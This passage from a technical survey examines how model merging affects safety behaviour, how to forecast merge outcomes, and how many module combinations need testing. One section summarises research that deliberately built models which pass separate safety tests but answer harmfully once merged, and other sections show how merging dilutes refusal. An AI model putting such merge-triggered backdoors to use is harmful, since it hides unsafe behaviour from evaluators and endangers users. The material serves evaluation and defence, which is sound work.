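| Merge, DARE then TIES | 0.8% | 85.3% | 72.9% |

The merges retained 88–95% of the refuser's gain in resisting attacks but at most 16% of the classifier's gain. They also refused 19–27% of harmless requests, compared with 7% for the base model. Most of the extra refusals came from the refuser, which refused 26% of harmless requests when tested alone.

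The classification scores don't show that the merged models stopped recognising harm, although Choudhary and colleagues describe this as refusal overwriting recognition. Random guessing among four levels would score about 25%, so a score near zero suggests that the models mostly failed to give a valid label. The plain average refused 81% of attacks and only 19% of harmless requests, so it could still tell many of them apart, but it could no longer report a harm level when asked.

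The two weight changes were almost at right angles, so they weren't cancelling each other out. The refuser's change was four to five times larger than the classifier's in every layer, probably in part because the refuser was trained on about 262,000 examples and the classifier on about 9,000. TIES favours large changes, and where the two changes had opposite signs, it kept the refuser's sign in 73.5% of cases.

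After the refuser was retrained on 9,000 examples, plain averaging produced a merge that refused 58.8% of attacks, but its classification score fell slightly, to 10.5%. With DARE followed by TIES, refusal of attacks dropped to 29.2%, about the base model's level, while classification rose to 20.0% and the merge answered 92.4% of harmless requests. Size explains part of the result, but not why classification did so badly under the other methods. The smaller refuser was also weaker when tested alone, refusing 77.0% of attacks. Rescaling the two original weight changes to the same size, as Zhu and colleagues did in their interaction measurements, would be a better test of the effect of size.

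### When refusal is one module among several

Merging can also weaken refusal. In *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026) merged five adapters, one each for maths, code, instructions, multilingual questions and safety. They measured how often the merged models refused the harmful requests in the HarmBench test. The table gives each method's best result across eight training lengths.

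| Method | Qwen3.5, 0.8 billion parameters | 2 billion | 4 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple averaging | 8.5% | 12.5% | 25.5% |
| Adding task vectors | 10.0% | 30.5% | 50.0% |
| TIES | 24.0% | 36.0% | 68.5% |

Averaging gives the safety adapter a mixing weight of one fifth, so dilution is a likely cause of the low refusal rates. Kozodoi and colleagues suggest that TIES does better because refusal depends on a small, concentrated set of weight changes, which trimming preserves. They don't report how often the model refused with only the safety adapter applied, so the table doesn't show how much of the adapter's effect each method retained.

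They also tested a method that adds adapters one at a time and keeps only those that improve the merged model's score. With this method, the largest model's refusal rate never exceeded 23%. They think the method may have left out the safety adapter because the score measured only skills. A developer who selects modules by benchmark score could unintentionally leave out a safety module in the same way.

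### Merges that changed little

Adding a harmless module often does little damage to a model that already refuses harmful requests. In *When Skills Meet Safety*, Ma, Shi and colleagues (2026) built 120 merged models by adding either a maths module or an "uncensored" module to one of three chat models. The uncensored module was made from a model with its refusals removed. They tested each merge on 400 harmful requests with fixed wording.

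Without either module, Qwen2.5-7B complied with 20% of the requests, Llama-3.1-8B with 17% and Mistral-7B with 48%. The maths module didn't raise the rate for Qwen or Llama at any mixing weight. Ma and colleagues traced most of its apparent safety benefit in these two models to how the graders scored copyright requests. On Mistral, which had weaker safety training, both modules raised the rate, to between 51% and 65%. Switching among four merging methods changed the results by no more than 3.5 points.

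The type of harmless module also mattered. Adding a general instruction module to Qwen raised compliance from 20% to 28%, although that module was not trained to reduce refusals. Qwen and Llama looked about equally safe on fixed requests, which are an easy test, but Qwen's merges were much more vulnerable to deliberate attacks. Qwen already had this weakness before any module was added.

Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, tested dilution more directly by merging instruction-tuned models with their versions from before instruction tuning. They measured accuracy on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and a safety score (higher is safer) on ToxiGen, a dataset of toxic and harmless statements about groups of people.

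| Share of the instruction-tuned model | Gemma-3-12B, ToxiGen | Gemma-3-12B, WMDP | Qwen2.5-7B, ToxiGen | Qwen2.5-7B, WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 50% | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 90% | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 100% | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Scores on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, hardly changed. This is some reassurance that merging doesn't create dangerous knowledge, but the two versions of each model had similar scores to begin with, so there was little suppressed knowledge for the test to reveal. A model can also answer the test correctly and still refuse to help someone use that knowledge, and WMDP doesn't measure whether those refusals survive merging.

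With a 90% share of the instruction-tuned model, Gemma kept only 35% of the safety gain that instruction tuning had produced on ToxiGen, and Qwen kept none. At the same share in the main merge, Gemma kept 98% of its gain in following instructions. The ToxiGen scores are hard to interpret, so this difference may not show that suppression is more fragile than skill. Gemma scored exactly 43.2 without instruction tuning and again at shares of 10%, 20% and 30%. This suggests that the models were giving the same answer to every question, so the test may measure how well they recognise toxic statements instead of how often they write them.

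Hu and colleagues argue that merging adds no new risk because a merge is at least as safe as the base model, which is already public. Their results don't fully support the claim about safety, since most of the Qwen merges scored slightly worse than the base model on both tests. The argument leaves out usefulness too. A merge that follows instructions almost perfectly but has lost some of its safety training could help a malicious user more than a base model that follows instructions poorly. The argument also doesn't apply to a company that keeps its base model private.

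### Deliberate failures and accidental ones

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Safe Models Merge into Danger*, deliberately built models that answered most harmful requests safely when tested separately but gave mostly harmful answers once merged. Some were clearly less safe than the originals even before merging. One Llama 2 model's rate of harmful answers rose from 3.1% to 26.3%, which a strict test could have caught. But both Mistral models stayed within 5 percentage points of the originals, so passing separate safety tests doesn't guarantee a safe merge. The result doesn't show how often developers produce such a merge by accident.

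The same study's control merges are more informative about accidents. Li and colleagues also merged the original, unmodified models and measured how often each gave a harmful answer to harmful requests:

| Model family | First parent | Second parent | Ordinary merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1% | 8.1% | 1.9% |
| Llama 3 | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.1% |
| Mistral | 25.0% | 21.9% | 24.0% |

All three merges stayed close to their parents. A more ordinary problem is an unsafe parent. Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues found in *Model merging and safety alignment* that popular merging methods pass on a parent's misalignment along with its expertise, though Zhou and Rodolà's merges show that a harmless partner can also dilute the misalignment.

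These studies don't give a rate for accidental failures. Three control merges are too few, and the 120 models that Ma and colleagues built come from only six pairings of a chat model with a module. Estimating the rate would require a random sample of the merges that developers make, with the same safety tests run on every parent and every merge. Even a very low rate would apply only to modules from developers who aren't trying to cause harm, so an evaluator who accepts modules from strangers also has to consider deliberate failures.

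## Predicting a combination before it is built

A library of modules soon has more combinations than anyone can test, so evaluators would benefit from forecasts based on the modules alone. Some forecasts use only the weight changes. Others also run each fine-tuned model on sample inputs, which takes more compute but captures some of the model's behaviour.

### Angles between weight changes

The measurement that takes the least compute is the cosine of the angle between two weight changes. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. Ilharco and colleagues found that task vectors for different tasks were nearly at right angles, and suggested that this was why adding them did little harm.

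Cosine similarity has been a poor guide to which merges work. *No Task Left Behind* (2025), which introduced the Iso-C merging method, found no correlation between a task vector's cosine similarity to the merged weight change and the share of the fine-tuned model's improvement that the merged model kept.

A cosine near zero can't show that two separately trained adapters hold different things, because such adapters can be nearly perpendicular whatever they have learned. *Mostly Reading* compared all 11,175 pairs of 150 adapters that each stored a different document, and every cosine was between 0.004 and 0.013. Each adapter starts from its own random A matrix, and random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost always close to perpendicular. Even two adapters trained with identical gradients would have a cosine of only about 0.002.

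A large cosine may still predict a bad merge. *When Model Merging Rivals Joint Multi-Task Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites an experiment that raised the cosine between task vectors while keeping each model's own performance fixed, and the merged model collapsed. This fits the earlier example of shared directions that add up too far. An evaluator could use the cosine to reject pairs that are too similar, but many pairs would pass and still merge badly.

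Two studies tried changing the angles, or the way a merge handles them. Sivaramakrishnan and colleagues trained adapters for subjects such as art, geography and history, intending to give each user access only to the subjects they were authorised to see. They merged two or three adapters at a time, either by plain averaging or by averaging the directions and sizes separately. The two methods gave virtually identical results, although the second should have done better if clashing directions caused the interference.

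This is a weak test for two reasons. The adapters' directions were already nearly parallel, so the two methods give almost the same merge. Also, the merged Llama models answered only about 0.5% of the factual questions correctly, about the same as without a subject adapter, so there was hardly any success for the angles to explain.

*Rethinking Inter-LoRA Orthogonality in Adapter Merging* used a better control and found that removing the overlap between adapters made almost no difference to how well the merged images showed both concepts. The study merged every pair of 30 adapters, each of which taught an image generator one concept. One method randomly dropped half of each adapter's outputs and let the remaining halves overlap. Another dropped just as many but made sure that no output came from both adapters. Five people compared the images, and the majority preferred the version without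 overlap in 52.7% of cases, which is close to even. The majority preferred a plain sum of the adapters to the version without overlap in 81.3% of cases, probably because dropping outputs lowered the image quality.

### Forecasting a collapse from the weights

The size of the weight changes is more informative than their angle, at least for severe failures. Lee, Eo and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting and Repairing Merge Collapse in Large Language Models*, calculate a score from how much the modules disagree about each weight. If two modules change a weight by 3 and −1, the average change is 1 and the variance is (2² + 2²)/2 = 4. They average this variance over the weights to get I, and the score is

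c√(I/K),

where K is the number of modules and c is the number by which the developer multiplies the average change. The calculation takes a few minutes on an ordinary processor.

The score was applied to 22 merges of language models, most with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Seven merges were destructive, meaning the merged model fell more than 10 points below its base model on six benchmarks or could no longer predict ordinary text. A single threshold on the score flagged five of these seven and none of the fifteen harmless merges.

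Lee and colleagues also fixed the threshold and predicted the outcomes of fourteen merges before testing them. Twelve predictions were right. Nine of the fourteen merges were harmless, so always predicting "harmless" would have been right nine times. The score correctly predicted three of the five failures. It missed a merge of a maths model with a finance model, which fell 31 points, and a merge of a coding model with its own instruction-tuned version, which fell 29. Both had scores well below the threshold.

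Although the score is defined as a variance, it seems to measure mainly the size of the changes. The average squared size of the changes separated destructive from harmless merges about as well as the variance did, while measures of how often the modules' signs disagreed varied in the opposite direction from the one expected.

An experiment with two 1.5-billion-parameter models supports this. Lee and colleagues trained one on Japanese web text and the other on biomedical abstracts. After a billion tokens each, the two could be merged without harm. Another billion tokens at five times the learning rate improved each model in its own field but pushed the pair's score over the threshold. The merged model then lost 20 points, as predicted.

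In this study, a merge is harmless if its performance stays near or above the base model's, even if it keeps none of the modules' skills. The score can help identify merges that are likely to collapse, but it does not predict whether a merge will keep those skills.

### Combining many measurements

In *Demystifying Mergeability*, Zhou, Zhao and colleagues (2026) combined 28 measurements to predict how much accuracy models keep after merging. They fine-tuned CLIP models on 20 image tasks and merged all 190 pairs using five methods. Before merging each pair, they measured the angle and distance between the weight changes that fine-tuning had produced, the overlap between the main singular directions of those changes, and the similarity of the two models' activations and gradients on sample images. They then fitted a weighted sum of these measurements to the merged model's accuracy as a share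 of the separate models' accuracy.

The forecast was tested on unfamiliar tasks by leaving out each task in turn, fitting the sum to the pairs that didn't involve it, and predicting the 19 pairs that did. The correlation between forecast and result was between 0.45 and 0.70, depending on the merging method and the model. Squared, these correlations mean that the forecast accounts for between a fifth and a half of the variation in results. That is enough to decide which pairs to try first, but not enough to skip testing them.

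The gradient measurements mattered most. A model's gradient shows how further training on its task would move each weight, so two models with very different gradients would move their shared weights in different directions. Such pairs merged worse under all five methods. Leaving out the gradient measurements lowered the average correlation from 0.54 to about 0.40 on one CLIP model and from 0.65 to about 0.52 on the other. Leaving out the angles, distances and lengths of the weight changes lowered it by only about 0.01.

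The other useful measurements varied with the merging method. Pairs of methods shared an average of 64% of their five most important measurements, and some measurements counted in favour of a merge under one method but against it under another. A forecast therefore needs to specify the merging method.

Gröger, Damjanović and Brbić (2026), in *To Align or Not To Align*, tried a simpler comparison on 392 merges of image classifiers. They gave the same 2,048 images to both models in each merge, found each image's ten nearest neighbours in each model's internal representation, and calculated the share of neighbours in common. This share had a correlation of 0.67 with the accuracy that the merge kept, compared with 0.25 for a standard measure of overall similarity between representations.

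Multiplying the neighbour score by a second score raised the correlation to 0.70. But the second score, which describes only how the base model was pretrained, reached 0.64 on its own. The 392 merges came from 14 base models, so the forecast may succeed largely by separating good base models from bad ones. An evaluator whose modules all share one base model needs to know how well the neighbour score ranks pairs of those modules.

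### Whether the module or its partner decides

If some modules merge well with anything, an evaluator could rate each module by testing it with a few partners. In *Will it Merge?*, Rahamim, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) argue that the premise is mostly true. They define a module's mergeability as its average score on its own task after merging with randomly chosen partners.

In their main experiment, each adapter taught a 3-billion-parameter Llama model one fact. They began with 1,931 multiple-choice questions, removed the 1,107 that the base model already answered correctly, and trained an adapter for each of the remaining 824. The training worked in 639 cases. Some of these adapters kept their fact in every merge and others almost never did, a wider spread than chance would produce.

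The best predictor was how close the base model had been to the right answer. The size of the weight change was a weak predictor, with a rank correlation of about 0.1. In a second collection of 81 adapters for different language tasks, adapters also scored higher after merging when the base model already did their task well.

These patterns may come partly from the scoring. Suppose two adapters each add 3 to the right answer's lead over its rival, measured in logits, and merging keeps a third of that effect. If the base model's lead was −0.5 on the first adapter's question and −2 on the second's, the merged model's leads are 0.5 and −1, so it gets only the first question right. Only the first adapter looks mergeable, even though both kept the same share of their effect. In the second collection, the score was accuracy after merging, so an adapter for a task that the base model already gets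 80% right could lose its whole effect and still score 80%.

To test whether partners matter, Rahamim and colleagues combined adapters that had survived every merge with partners of high and low mergeability. The adapters kept their facts almost regardless of the partner. However, the researchers had selected these adapters because they survived with random partners, which explains some of that stability. Testing adapters with middling scores, which survive some merges and not others, would be more informative.

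Zhou and colleagues reach the opposite conclusion, that success depends on the partner and the merging method. They studied whole image classifiers instead of single facts, and scored each pair by averaging the accuracy of both tasks. Rahamim and colleagues averaged over partners, which hides any effect of a particular partner. Both results could be true if modules differ in general robustness and some pairs also conflict. Splitting the results for all 190 pairs into an average for each module and a remainder for each pairing would show how much the modules and the pairings each contribute.

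The studies agree more about the merging method. When Rahamim and colleagues replaced their usual method, which was designed for LoRA adapters, with TIES or simple averaging, more adapters received high scores, so an adapter's score under one method may not apply under another.

### Forecasting outputs with a derivative

Hidekel and Raviv forecast the merged model's outputs directly, including which individual answers will change. They start from a model fine-tuned for task A and ask what happens to its answers when a developer adds task B's vector, τ_B, at mixing weight α. Their forecast is

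z_A(θ_A + ατ_B) ≈ z_A(θ_A) + αJ_A(θ_A)τ_B.

Here θ_A is the list of weights in the model fine-tuned for task A, and z_A denotes its logits on task A's inputs. J_A is the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives of every logit with respect to every weight. The full table would be enormous, but the forecast requires only its product with τ_B, which software can compute without writing out the table. This Jacobian-vector product gives the rate at which each logit changes as the weights start to move in the direction of τ_B. Computing it for a language model with 1.4 billion parameters took about 2.4 times as long as running the model normally.

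The forecast has four steps:

1. Run the model for task A on 256 of the task's inputs and record its logits.
2. Compute the Jacobian-vector product for the same inputs.
3. Multiply it by α and add the result to the logits.
4. Take the highest forecast logit for each input as the merged model's answer. Comparing these answers with the original ones shows which should change, and comparing them with the correct labels gives a forecast of accuracy.

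Hidekel and Raviv tested this on all 30 ordered pairs of six image tasks, using a CLIP model with 88 million parameters. The table compares the forecast with the assumption that accuracy won't change.

| Mixing weight of task B's vector | Average error of the forecast (points) | Average error when assuming no change (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.26 |
| 0.4 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| 1.0 | 2.38 | 4.70 |

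The forecast halved the error at each strength. At a mixing weight of 0.4, it correlated at 0.75 with the accuracy each pair lost, compared with 0.12 for the cosine between task vectors.

The forecast also helped predict which individual answers would change. At a mixing weight of 0.2, only 1% of answers changed. The forecast flagged 82% of these, and 79% of the answers it flagged did change. Flagging the model's lowest-confidence answers instead would have been right 57% of the time.

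### Why the derivative belongs at the receiving model

The derivative is better computed at module A's model than at the base model, even though every task vector starts from the base model. The two-layer network from the section on interference shows why. Its output is w₁ × w₂, and both weights start at 1. Module B raises w₂ by 1, which adds 1 to the output in the base model but 1.5 once module A has raised w₁ to 1.5. A derivative computed at module A's model therefore gives the correct prediction for the combined output, 1.5 + 1.5 = 3, while one computed at the base model gives 1.5 + 1 = 2.5.

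Additive forecasts have the same weakness, since they too rely on module B's effect on the base model.

To see how much this matters in real models, Hidekel and Raviv computed the derivative at several places and compared the predicted change in the logits with the actual change. A cosine of 1 means the two changes point in the same direction.

| Where they computed the derivative | Cosine between forecast and real change |
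|---|---|
| The receiving model (fine-tuned for task A) | 0.95 |
| A random direction away from it, as far as the base model is | 0.95 |
| The same distance away, but tilted 45° towards the base model | 0.35 |
| A model fine-tuned for a third task | 0.35 |
| The base model | 0.12 |

The forecast fails when the move away from the receiving model undoes what that model learned for task A. Distance alone is not the cause, since a random move of the same length did no harm. Most of the change in the model's response to another task's vector happens very early in fine-tuning. Within about the first 20 of 2,000 training steps, the response had turned 45 degrees from the base model's.

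The gap was smaller in trials with LoRA adapters for language models. The cosine was between 0.77 and 0.98 at the receiving model and between 0.11 and 0.68 at the base model.

### Why a full merge needs two readings

A derivative describes the effect of small changes, but a full merge can change the weights a lot. In the two-layer network, merging both modules at half strength gives w₁ = 1.25 and w₂ = 1.5, for an output of 1.875. Compared with module A's model, w₁ falls by 0.25 and w₂ rises by 0.5. The derivatives at module A's weights are 1 for w₁ and 1.5 for w₂. Using only these derivatives, the predicted change is −0.25 + 0.75 = 0.5, which gives an output of 2 instead of the actual 1.875.

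The forecast is too high because the derivatives change on the way to the merge. Derivatives measured a quarter of the way there give a change of 0.4375, and those measured three quarters of the way give 0.3125. The average of these two changes is 0.375, which gives the correct output of 1.875.

Two readings are not always exact in a real network, but Hidekel and Raviv found a large improvement for complete merges of six image tasks:

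| Merging method | Accuracy error with one reading (points) | Accuracy error with two readings (points) |
|---|---|---|
| RegMean | 4.0 | 1.1 |
| Iso-C | 3.5 | 2.1 |
| TIES | 11.8 | 3.2 |
| Adding task vectors | 11.3 | 3.1 |

To get this accuracy, an evaluator has to set the model's weights to a point partway to the merge for each reading. At the speed measured for the 1.4-billion-parameter language model, two readings take nearly five times as long as running the finished merge on the same inputs. An evaluator who wants to know about only one configuration might as well build it, but the forecast saves time when there are many similar configurations to compare.

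### Comparing many merges at once

Hidekel and Raviv's LR-Merge predicts a merged model's outputs before the model is built. It starts from an existing merge and computes how each task vector would affect the outputs on every task. It stores these effects so that it can predict the logits for any nearby choice of mixing weights as a weighted sum of stored numbers. It then finds the mixing weights whose predicted answers best match those of the separate fine-tuned models. This requires sample inputs from each task but no correct labels. Finally, it recomputes the effects at the new merge and repeats the search once.

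Scoring a candidate this way took 1.3 milliseconds, while building and running it took 1.56 seconds. The forecast ranked 60 candidates close to the starting merge almost as well as direct tests on the same inputs did. LR-Merge raised the average accuracy of RegMean merges from 80.7% to 82.7% for eight image tasks and from 71.1% to 77.3% for twenty.

LR-Merge's results also depended on where the derivatives were computed. On six tasks, it improved a RegMean merge from 87.5% to 90.6%, but computing the derivatives at the base model lowered the merge's score to 83.7%.

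Hidekel and Raviv's result is the closest to an evaluator's problem. Using one set of stored readings, they ranked all 57 subsets of two or more tasks from a set of six by the predicted accuracy of the merged model. Their ranking had a rank correlation of 0.88 with the actual ranking.

Some of that ranking is probably easy, because accuracy tends to fall as a merge includes more tasks. In one of their experiments, it fell from 90.5% for two tasks to 75.8% for six when they simply added the task vectors. Ranking subsets by size alone would be a useful baseline. A ranking doesn't show whether a particular subset is good enough to release, which would require a forecast of its score.

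### Behaviour that no forecast covers

Most of these results come from image classifiers, which choose an answer from a fixed list. In a trial with five adapters on a 410-million-parameter language model, Hidekel and Raviv's forecast had a rank correlation of 0.77 with the change in loss on existing text, but 0.02 with how much the model's own writing deteriorated. When a model writes freely, each word depends on the words it has already generated, so one changed word can alter everything after it.

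A forecast for language models that covers safety would be more useful, but there is still no evidence that one works. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting Mergeability of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning Updates*, propose MergeProbe, which would use the first 10% of an adapter's training to predict how well it will merge with others, including a safety adapter. The reported 91.4% average retention comes from a simulator and pilot runs, so it doesn't establish that the method works on real merges. Lee and colleagues tested real language models but did not measure safety behaviour, which they advise developers to test separately after merging.

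The derivative forecast doesn't need labels to show that an answer will change. An evaluator could try it on harmful requests to see whether the first words of a refusal become less likely. This would be a new use of the method and would cover only the requests the evaluator chose. Forecasts of retained accuracy, by contrast, need a known task and a way to score it, and a behaviour that first appears in the merge may have neither.

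Derivatives can also miss such behaviour on the input that triggers it. Suppose two modules each add 0.55 to the input of the threshold neuron, which outputs nothing until its input exceeds 1. In module A's model the neuron's input is 0.55, and a small increase has no effect, so a prediction based on one reading is that nothing will change. The two readings used for full merges are taken at inputs of about 0.69 and 0.96, where the neuron still outputs nothing, so they miss the change too. In the merged model the input is 1.1, which is enough to activate the neuron.

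## How many configurations would need testing

Forecasts don't cover all behaviour, so an evaluator still has to build and test combined models. The number of configurations doubles with each added on/off module, and it grows faster when modules can run at several strengths. The last column below uses the seven mixing weights from Zhu and colleagues' grid.

| Modules | On or off | Off, half or full strength | Seven mixing weights |
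|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16 | 81 | 2,401 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 59,049 | about 282 million |
| 20 | 1,048,576 | about 3.5 billion | about 80 quadrillion |

If one evaluation takes an hour, a single machine needs about six weeks to test every configuration of ten on/off modules and about 120 years for twenty. Settings unrelated to modules multiply the number of configurations. In *Pimp My LLM*, Zine, Quinton and Rouvoy (2026) modelled the options that control how one software library generates text, such as the amount of randomness in word choice. The 67 options allow about 9.37 trillion valid configurations, so the researchers measured only small samples.

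The number of tests an evaluator needs depends on what the tests are meant to establish:

| Aim | 4 modules | 10 modules | 20 modules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test every on/off configuration | 16 | 1,024 | 1,048,576 |
| Measure every interaction among up to three modules | 15 | 176 | 1,351 |
| Measure every interaction between two modules | 11 | 56 | 211 |
| Try every on/off setting of every pair | 5 | 6 | 8 |
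| Show with 95% confidence that under 5% of configurations are bad | all 16 | 59 | 59 |

### Measuring every interaction

To measure every two-module interaction among 20 modules, an evaluator has to test 211 configurations: the base model, the 20 single modules and the 190 pairs. Testing the 1,140 trios as well would bring the total to 1,351.

If interactions among three or more modules are all zero, the 211 scores determine the scores of the other 1,048,365 configurations. For three modules the forecast is

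f(ABC) = f(AB) + f(AC) + f(BC) − f(A) − f(B) − f(C) + f(none).

Measurement error makes this much less useful for large combinations. To forecast the score with all 20 modules on, the evaluator adds the 190 pair scores, subtracts every single-module score 18 times and adds the base score 171 times. If each score has an independent standard error of 1 point, the forecast has a standard error of about 190 points, compared with 2.6 points for three modules. Measuring all these interactions takes at least 211 configurations, but the evaluator can limit the growth in error by choosing a different 211 that includes configurations with many modules on.

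The small configurations are the right ones to test if customers will use no others. A developer who never allows more than two of the 20 modules on at once offers 211 configurations and can test them all.

### Covering every pair

An evaluator who only wants to know whether anything goes wrong can use far fewer tests. A covering array is a list of configurations in which every on/off setting of any t modules appears at least once. With t = 2, each pair has four settings: both on, both off, only the first on, and only the second on. Five configurations are enough for four modules:

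| Test | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | on | on | on | on |
| 2 | off | off | off | on |
| 3 | off | off | on | off |
| 4 | off | on | off | off |
| 5 | on | off | off | off |

Modules A and C, for example, are both on in test 1 and both off in test 2. C is on without A in test 3, and A is on without C in test 5. The tests also cover all four combinations for each of the other five pairs.

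*Optimal Combinatorial Testing with Constraints* (Serra, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for the smallest array. N tests can cover every pair among as many modules as there are ways to choose N/2 items (rounded up) from N − 1. Five tests are enough for four modules, because there are four ways to choose three items from four. Seven tests are enough for 15 modules and eight for 35, so a library of 20 needs eight. So few are needed because each test of 20 modules tries one setting of each of the 190 pairs.

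The array for four modules consists of each module alone and all of them together. Roland and colleagues tested all five of these configurations in GRAM, so they had already covered every pair in this sense, although they never ran a model with exactly two modules on. In the array, A and B are on together only when C and D are on too. If C suppresses a fault that A and B cause together, all five tests will pass, and a customer who has only A and B will encounter the fault.

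To catch that fault, the evaluator has to cover every on/off combination of any three modules, including A and B on with C off. This doesn't take many more tests. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010) gives an array of 13 tests for ten switches and reports that 33 tests are enough for 34 switches, so 33 would also be enough for 20 modules.

Trying more mixing weights per module adds more tests than adding modules does. Two modules with three weights each have nine joint settings, so covering every pair takes at least nine tests, and with seven weights each it takes at least 49. *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing* (Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, 2004) describes a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. One tool covered every pair of values in 180 tests, out of 10²⁰ possible combinations. They estimate that covering every combination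 of values for any four inputs would take about 20,000 tests.

If a developer never lets a customer have both A and B, Test 1 becomes impossible, and it was the only test that had any other pair on together. Two new tests, one with everything on except A and one with everything on except B, restore the missing pairs. Serra and colleagues note that finding the smallest array becomes NP-hard once some pairs are forbidden, which means no known method solves every case quickly. An evaluator can still use an array slightly larger than necessary.

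### Finding which modules caused a failure

Suppose test 1 fails and the other four pass. Each module passed alone, so the fault must come from a combination, which could be any of the six pairs, any of the four trios or all four modules together. The evaluator needs more tests to find out which of these eleven combinations is responsible. Testing the six pairs separately would show whether two modules are enough to cause the fault.

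The more modules a system has, the more combinations could have caused a failed test. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei point out that a single test of 20 switches contains 4,845 groups of four. They narrow the search by ruling out any combination that also appears in a passing test. This assumes that the system always gives the same result for the same settings and that nothing else in the passing configuration hides the fault.

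One of their examples shows how a hidden fault can mislead the search. A short program has five switches, a to e, and a fault in the code that runs when c and d are on. The program never reaches that code if a and b are both on. Some tests with c and d on therefore pass, so elimination wrongly rules out that pair. The analysis instead attributes the failures to two three-switch combinations, c and d on with a off, and c and d on with b off. A safety module could hide a fault in a merged model in much the same way.

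Language models also violate the assumption that test results are repeatable. If a merged model complies with a harmful request in one attempt out of ten, one passed test doesn't rule out a fault in any of the combinations in that configuration. The evaluator has to repeat each request often enough to estimate a rate and decide what rate counts as a failure.

### Bounding the share of bad configurations

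An evaluator can also test a random sample of configurations and draw a conclusion about all of them. If 5% of configurations would fail the test, each random one would pass with probability 0.95, and 59 in a row would pass with probability 0.95⁵⁹, or about 4.8%. So if 59 random configurations all pass, the evaluator can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 5% of all configurations would fail. Showing with the same confidence that fewer than 1% would fail takes 299 passes in a row, and fewer than 0.1% takes 2,995.

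These numbers hold however many modules there are and however they interact, but only if every test passes. If one of the 59 fails, the evaluator can claim at the same confidence only that fewer than about 8% of configurations are bad. An evaluator who plans to tolerate one failure needs 93 tests to support the 5% claim.

The bound also applies only to the kind of configuration the evaluator draws. If each of 20 modules is on with probability one half, about 96% of draws have between six and fourteen modules on. Only 0.13% of configurations have three or fewer modules on, so 59 draws will probably include none. If most customers have one to three modules, the evaluator should draw from the configurations customers use.

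Even if only a small share of configurations are bad, some of those may have a serious fault. The table shows how likely random tests are to find a fault that appears whenever certain modules are all on.

| Modules that must be on | Share of configurations with the fault | Chance that 59 tests find it | Chance that 299 tests find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 4 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 3 | 1 in 8 | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
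| 5 | 1 in 32 | 85% | over 99.9% |
| 7 | 1 in 128 | 37% | 90% |
| 10 | 1 in 1,024 | 6% | 25% |

Testing 299 random configurations would probably miss a fault that occurs only when ten particular modules are combined, and the claim that fewer than 1% of configurations are bad would still be true. But a customer who has those ten modules would always have the fault. Finding it with 95% probability takes about 3,070 random tests.

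Random testing is good at finding faults that involve only a few modules. With 20 modules, 59 random configurations almost certainly include every setting of every pair, and they miss on average only three or four of the 9,120 settings of three modules. An evaluator who can run 59 tests therefore gets nearly everything the eight-test array provides, plus a bound on the share of bad configurations. The eight-test array makes sense when each evaluation is very expensive.

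### How many conditions software faults need

All these shortcuts work best if faults rarely need many modules at once. Most of the evidence for this comes from ordinary software. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo read 329 error reports from a large NASA system for storing and analysing scientific data, and counted how many conditions had to hold for each failure to occur. They compared the results with earlier studies, including one of recalled medical devices. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei later collected figures for several systems:

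| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Web browser | Web server | NASA data system | Network security |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% | 17% |
| 2 or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% | 62% |
| 3 or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% | 87% |
| 4 or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% | 98% |
| 6 or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The US standards agency NIST calls this pattern the interaction rule. Its *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* states that all or nearly all failures involve one to six factors, but that testing on this basis can still miss defects.

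Even for the systems in the table, the evidence is incomplete, because error reports cover only failures that somebody noticed. A fault that needs ten conditions seldom causes a failure, so it may exist without ever being reported. The medical figures also leave out most of the recalls, because only 109 of 342 had enough information to count the conditions. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei add that as developers fix the easy faults, those that remain may need more conditions.

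Testing every configuration avoids the problem of unreported failures. Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2018) did this for JHipster, a program that generates web applications, in *Test them all, is it worth it?*. They ran all 26,257 configurations on 80 machines over four nights, after about eight months of work to automate the tests. They found that 35.7% of the configurations failed, and that six interactions, each involving at most four options, explained most of the failures.

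The result supports the interaction rule for one program. It also shows that hand-picked tests can perform badly. The 12 configurations that JHipster's developers routinely tested missed all six faults, while 12 drawn at random would have had a 99.5% chance of including at least one that failed.

Other studies have found faults that depend on more options. *A Comparison of 10 Sampling Algorithms for Configurable Systems* (Medeiros, Kästner and colleagues, 2016) examined 135 known faults in 24 C programs. Nearly 84% depended on one or two options, but some depended on as many as seven. Testing two configurations, one with every option on and one with every option off, exposed more than 66% of the faults. Those two tests can't expose a fault that needs one option on and another off, such as one the paper describes in an image-processing library.

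Bächle, Hofmayer and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of T-Wise Interaction Sampling for Vulnerability Discovery*, looked for security weaknesses by running an automatic code checker on samples of configurations. Arrays that cover pairs of options produced noticeably more warnings than arrays that cover single options, and going on to trios added fewer. Such a levelling-off in the number of faults found can mean that the remaining ones are hard to reach, rather than that few remain. In BusyBox, a collection of system tools with 1,027 options, the researchers found that most of the warnings produced only by the trio arrays needed six options, and that the arrays had included those settings by luck.

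### Why neural networks may differ

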